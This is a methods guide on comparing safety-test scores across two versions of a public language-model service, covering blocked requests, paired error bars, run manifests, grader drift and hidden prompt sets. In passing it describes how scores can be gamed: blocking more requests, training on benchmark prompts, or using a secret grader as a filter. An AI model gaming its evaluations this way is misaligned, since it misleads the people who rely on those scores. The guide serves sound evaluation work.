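How to score a blocked, rerouted or failed request depends on what the score is for. Whatever the purpose, testers should retry technical errors with a generous time limit and separately report any that remain.

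| Question | Blocked prompts | Answers from a fallback model |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the service give harmful help? | Count as safe | Include |
| How does the model respond to the prompts it receives? | Drop and report the number | Drop |
| How would the model respond without filters? | Needs a safeguards-off run | Needs a safeguards-off run |
| How often does the service fail harmless users? | Count as refusals | Report separately |

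The first question is the natural one for most comparisons of public systems, which supports Arrieta and colleagues' choice. The second rate can help explain a change, but it shouldn't be used to rank the two versions, because their filters may have let through different prompts.

When blocks count as safe, a company can improve its score by blocking more. The only check on this is the over-refusal rate, which has to be measured on the same system at about the same time. Arrieta and colleagues sent no harmless prompts, so their results can't show whether the filter that blocked 45% of their harmful prompts would also have blocked harmless questions about medicines or crime.

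A test with only harmful prompts can miss changes in how a model handles harmless requests, as Fable 5 shows. Anthropic says it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and deliberately set its classifiers to stop some requests that were probably harmless. The August update would have improved scores only on harmless questions, such as how to interpret a blood test. On dangerous biology questions, it might have slightly raised the harmful-compliance rate. July's stricter cybersecurity classifier would have improved the score on harmful prompts but worsened it on ordinary coding.

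Fallback also complicates the over-refusal rate. If Fable 5 answers 900 of 1,000 harmless questions, Opus answers 80 and 20 get no answer, the over-refusal rate is 2% for a user who accepts any competent answer, but the service failed 10% of the time for a customer paying for Fable 5.

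## A procedure for comparing two versions

Measuring the change between two versions is easier than measuring either version exactly. A strict grader or an oddly worded prompt affects both scores, and much of that error cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. But it cancels only if the tester runs both versions under the same conditions, which they can't be sure of when they copy one score from an old report.

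### The steps in order

1. State the question and the access path. For example: "Does the new version give harmful help less often than the old one to a developer who has an ordinary paid account and uses the default settings of the company's own API?" The question determines how to score blocks and whether to turn fallback on. It also warns readers not to apply the result to the app.

2. Freeze the prompts, settings, grader and scoring rule before seeing any results, and include harmless prompts. A tester who picks the scoring rule afterwards may favour one version without meaning to. The exact layout of the prompts matters too. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite research in which formatting alone shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The tester can find bugs with a few practice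 prompts that don't count towards the score.

3. Run the two versions on the same days. Send each prompt to both within minutes, in random order and from the same account, so that a new filter, a busy server or a hidden date affects both about equally. If the old version ran on Monday and the new one on Friday, anything the provider changed that week would look like a difference between versions. And if the provider restricts the account partway through, the tester still has complete pairs up to that point.

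4. Repeat each prompt, perhaps five times per version, and spread the repeats over several days. The same system can give different verdicts on the same prompt, and repeats show how often each version does so.

5. Add an anchor run on an open model, using fixed weights and serving software on the tester's own machine. If its score differs from the last comparison by more than chance would explain, the tester's software or grader has probably changed. This run can't reveal changes in the provider's filters, but a fresh run of the old version can.

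6. Keep every raw response, including error codes, stop reasons and fragments. Other researchers can then regrade the answers or apply a different scoring rule.

7. Grade all the answers together at the end, in random order and without version names. If the grader's behaviour shifts partway through, the shift will then affect both versions about equally.

8. Publish a run manifest and the verdict on each prompt. Readers need the individual verdicts to calculate the uncertainty correctly, because the overall rates don't show which prompts the versions failed on.

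### The run manifest

A run manifest records everything another tester would need to repeat the run. Published papers often omit even basic details. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that in more than a fifth, it was difficult or impossible to determine exactly which model had produced the results. In the paper's own experiments, resistance to jailbreaks varied with the model snapshot and the numerical precision of the weights.

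*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends recording the endpoint, access dates, settings, and exact text of system prompts and grading instructions. One benchmark it examines in detail, AIR 2024, named GPT-4o as its grader but didn't fully record the grader's settings or whether the researchers had used the API or the app.

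The manifest below includes these items and adds others that matter for a public endpoint.

| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Question | The comparison, the main score, the scoring rule and the date the tester fixed them |
| System | Provider, model name requested, model name returned, snapshot or alias, any fingerprint |
| Access path | Endpoint address, gateway or reseller, account type and age, special approvals, user identifiers |
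| Time | Start and end of every request, with the time zone |
| Settings | Every setting sent, and whether the endpoint accepted, ignored or rejected it; system message; output limit; streaming, caching and fallback |
| Prompts | Exact text, version of the set, language, the scenario each prompt belongs to, order of sending |
| Responses | Raw output, stop reasons, error codes, the model that wrote each part, retries and timeouts |
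| Grader | Model and version, settings, full instructions, raw verdicts, results of human checks |
| Anchor run | Checksum of the weights, number format, hardware, serving software |
| Test software | Code version, time limit, retry rule |
| Provider's documents | Saved copies of the changelog and model card from the dates of the run |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. A tester who publishes the checksum of a secret prompt set can later prove that both versions received the same prompts without revealing them.

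Some raw answers will be too dangerous to publish. The tester can share those only with vetted researchers and still publish the verdicts, with a number in place of each prompt.

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), adds a label for the purpose of each run. Without this label, someone could later mistake a debugging run for the final test.

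### Calculating the change

Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 harmful prompts once to each version and gets these verdicts.

| | New version harmful | New version safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version harmful | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Old version safe | 15 | 945 | 960 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

The harmful-compliance rate falls from 4.0% to 2.5%, a change of −1.5 percentage points. Only the 45 prompts with different verdicts contribute to that change. Let f be the number of prompts the new version fixed (30), r the number on which it got worse (15) and N the total. Then

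change = (r − f) / N = −1.5 points

standard error = √[(f + r) − (f − r)² / N] / N = √44.775 / 1,000 = 0.67 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −2.8 to −0.2 points. It excludes zero, which suggests a real improvement, though perhaps a very small one.

A tester who ignored the pairing and treated the runs as two unrelated samples would use a different formula:

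standard error = √[0.040 × 0.960 / 1,000 + 0.025 × 0.975 / 1,000] = 0.79 points

The interval would then run from about −3.1 to +0.1, so the same data would no longer rule out zero. Pairing helps because the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts. If their failures were unrelated, both versions would give harmful responses to only about one of the 1,000 prompts, but here they both do so on ten. Miller recommends paired analysis for this reason in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 paper on the statistics of AI tests.

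A few grading errors could still change the result. If the grader had wrongly marked the old version's answers as harmful on three of the 30 fixed prompts, correcting those verdicts would shift the interval to about −2.5 to +0.1. The tester should read the 45 changed pairs by hand, which takes little time, and a random sample of the other pairs, since the grader may have missed harmful answers there.

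If the old version had scored 3.0% when its developer first published a result, a tester who copied that figure instead of rerunning the old version would report a change of only −0.5 points and miss most of the improvement that the side-by-side run found. Without the original verdicts, the tester would also have to use the unpaired formula, which gives an interval of about −1.9 to +0.9 points.

Repeats reduce the uncertainty, but only up to a point. With K answers per prompt from each version, the tester first calculates the share of harmful answers for each prompt and then the change in that share. The standard error of the average change is

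√[(V_prompts + V_answers / K) / N]

V_prompts measures how much the true change varies from prompt to prompt, and V_answers measures the random variation in a single pair of answers. If each accounts for half the variance in the example, running each prompt five times shrinks the margin from ±1.3 points to ±1.0, and unlimited repeats would shrink it only to ±0.9. Adding prompts reduces the contribution of both to the margin. A tester who treated the five repeats of each prompt as separate prompts, 5,000 in all, would report a margin of ±0.6, which is too narrow.

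Related prompts cause a similar problem. *BioDisclose* presents each of 24 scenarios in 20 ways. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the example were 50 scenarios with 20 wordings each, and the changes within a scenario had a correlation of 0.1. The variance would be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, the margin would grow from ±1.3 to ±2.2 points, and the data would no longer show a clear improvement. Miller recommends grouping related questions when calculating the standard error.

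NIST, the US standards agency, describes a more elaborate approach in its publication AI 800-3. The approach uses generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences between questions as well as between models. NIST applied it to 22 language models and found that it often quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The three benchmarks in that analysis measure knowledge and reasoning, not refusals.

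The tester can use the same arithmetic to check in advance whether a test is large enough. If the true change were −1.5 points, the confidence interval from a single run of 1,000 prompts like the one above would exclude zero only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 1,600 prompts. The harmless prompts need a separate calculation.

### Separating grader drift from endpoint drift

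In the example, the old version scored 3.0% at publication and 4.0% in the new run. The provider may have changed something behind the endpoint, or the grader may now judge the same answers differently (grader drift). If someone kept the original answers, the tester can regrade them to check for grader drift.

| Old version's answers | Original grader, March | Current grader, October |
|---|---|---|
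| Collected in March | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Collected in October | Possible only if the March grader still exists | 4.0% |

The grader accounts for the rise from 3.0% to 3.6%, because the March answers are identical in both columns. The October column uses one grader throughout, so the rise from 3.6% to 4.0% comes from the answers. That 0.4-point rise is a net difference of four prompts, which could easily be chance. Regrading the stored answers a few times would show how much the current grader's verdicts vary from run to run.

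Researchers have often graded language models with the Perspective API, a Google service that scores how toxic a text is. Google retrained the system from time to time, so the same text could receive a different score later. In a 2023 paper, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues warned that studies had compared new results with toxicity scores copied from earlier work. They used a more recent version of the API to rescore the models in HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, and the ranking of the models changed.

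An open model makes a more stable grader because the tester can keep its weights. For most of its tests, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) averaged the scores of two graders, a dated version of GPT-4o and the open model Llama 3.1 405B. If OpenAI withdrew that version of GPT-4o, later testers could still run the Llama half of the grading.

A grader can also refuse to grade. When Kaiyom and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade one weak model's answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests and jailbreaks, it graded only 72.8% of them, while GPT-4o graded them all. Claude tended to refuse when the answers were more harmful, so dropping the ungraded ones would have made the weak model look safer. If a grader's provider tightened its safeguards between two runs, the harmful-compliance rate could fall for the same reason. Testers should therefore count ungraded answers and have a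 person judge them.

### When the old version or a setting is gone

Once the provider announces a model's retirement date, testers can run the old version alongside its successor before that date, repeating each test more times than usual.

If the old version is no longer available but its raw answers were saved, the tester can regrade them with the current grader and compare them with the new version's answers to the same prompts. The comparison is still paired, and grader drift no longer affects it. But the answers come from different dates, so any change in the provider's filters between those dates affects the apparent difference between versions.

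If version A has been retired, a tester can sometimes compare it with version C through an intermediate version, B. Suppose the tester ran A and B together in spring and found a change of −1.0 points, with a margin of ±1.3. In autumn, after A's retirement, the tester runs B and C together and finds a change of −0.8 ± 1.3. The estimated change from A to C is −1.8 points, with a margin of √(1.3² + 1.3²), or about ±1.8. This estimate assumes that anything that changed between spring and autumn would have affected A in the same way as B. If the tester has neither stored answers nor an intermediate version tested alongside both, the tester should publish the new version's score without claiming a change.

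Benchmarks also go out of date. Under the AILuminate rules that Ghosh and colleagues describe, anyone who publishes results from a withdrawn version must label them "obsolete". New results from a withdrawn version may appear in scientific papers only alongside results from the latest one. Running both versions once on the same system would show how much of a change in score comes from the new questions.

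When the new version lacks a setting that the old one had, the two should be compared at their defaults. Suppose the old version scores 3.2% at temperature zero and 4.0% at its default temperature, while the new version has no temperature setting and scores 2.5%. Comparing the defaults gives a change of −1.5 points. Using the old temperature-zero score would give −0.7 points and mix the effect of the setting with the effect of the new version. The default is also closer to what most customers get. AILuminate requires settings that match the defaults users receive or those the developer clearly recommends.

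When an API doesn't allow temperature zero, extra repeats reduce the random variation that testers used that setting to avoid, though they can't recreate the setting itself. Testers should record in the manifest that the setting was unavailable, because a blank field could also mean that they forgot to fill it in.

### Public and hidden prompts

Anyone can rerun a benchmark with public prompts, but developers can also train on them, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. Hidden prompts reduce that risk but prevent independent checking. AILuminate uses both kinds, with a practice set and an official set of 12,000 prompts each, drawn at random from the same pool. MLCommons publishes 10% of the practice set and provides the rest on request. It keeps the official set confidential and holds more prompts in reserve so it can replace some of the official ones and look for signs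 of training on the test.

MLCommons also keeps its grader secret, because a developer could otherwise use it as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe. So an outsider with the 1,200 public prompts can repeat only part of the test and must use a different grader.

Because both sets come from one pool, a system that has never seen any of the prompts should score about the same on each. If a new version gave harmful answers to 1.0% of 1,000 practice prompts and 2.5% of 1,000 hidden ones, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Training on the practice prompts would be a likely explanation, especially if the old version showed no gap.

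However, every API run reveals the hidden prompts to the company under test. With two versions and five repeats, the provider receives each prompt ten times. Ghosh and colleagues list this exposure among the ways a benchmark can fail. One remedy they list is never sending prompts to the developer, but that would rule out testing closed models through their own public endpoints. Another is confirming with the developer's engineers that the company won't record the prompts.

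Reusing the same hidden prompts for each release can favour the newest version, because its developer may have seen them before training it. Testers can avoid this by running both versions on fresh prompts for each comparison. They can't do this if they copy the old version's scores from an earlier test, because a fair comparison then requires the original prompts.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, developers can submit models to a closed environment where NIST tests them on unseen data. This keeps the test questions private, but a submitted model may lack the filters and hidden instructions of the public service. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, not refusals.

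Private test builders also risk exposing their questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a NIST centre. Scale's head of policy stressed that it was important to keep the data away from models, which "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale has tested roughly 30 models on DualChem, and any developer whose own API it used has received the questions.

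### What existing standards leave out

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of its guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes three parts: choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST calls them preliminary. The announcement mentions reproducibility as a goal but doesn't discuss refusals, safety filters or endpoints that change between runs. NIST planned separate guidelines for other kinds of evaluation, and in November it requested comments on a draft about uplift, meaning how much AI increases what a person can do (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

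The International Network's guide builds on the January draft and matches much of the procedure above. It recommends using the same grader and scoring criteria for every system, making several attempts at each question, and recording whether safeguards were on. But it mainly covers measuring capabilities and explicitly excludes refusal testing. It also gives no instructions for rerunning an old version alongside a new one, or for replacing a retired model or missing setting.

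The International Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences, which may reveal a faulty or degraded service. For safety scores, a mismatch is a useful warning sign but weak evidence of a fault, because the developer may have switched the filters off, used another version of the test or published an error.

In eight guidelines for software engineering research, Baltes and colleagues ask researchers to report model versions and settings, keep records of interactions, check outputs against human judgment and include an open model as a baseline. That baseline could serve as an anchor run if researchers fixed its weights and software and reran it for each comparison. Baltes and colleagues focus on reporting and don't claim to replace advice on designing experiments, so a study could follow the reporting advice and still run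 its two versions months apart.

HELM Safety gives the benchmark itself a version number. Version 1.0 combines five safety tests and covers 24 models, many identified by date. Kaiyom and colleagues warn that their result for the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't apply to the October release. However, a provider can still change the filters around a dated model even if the benchmark's version stays the same. The published scores also have no error bars, and the ranking averages all five tests, so an improvement on one can hide a decline on another.

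AILuminate has the most direct rule against drift. A developer that advertises a result must keep the same weights, system prompt and safety features as in the test, and must clearly describe any altered system as untested. MLCommons can check compliance by technical means or periodic declarations, and a violation can lead to a permanent ban. The rule covers only advertised results, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has followed it.

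The full procedure is also expensive. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, two versions and five repeats, it takes 20,000 API requests, plus 10,000 answers from the anchor model. The International Network says it is still an open question which practices testers with little money should put first. In the worked example, five repeats narrowed the margin by about 0.3 points, while rerunning the old version changed the estimate by a full point, which suggests putting the rerun before the repeats. A small team could send each prompt once to each version, for 4,000 requests in all, and save the raw answers for others to regrade.
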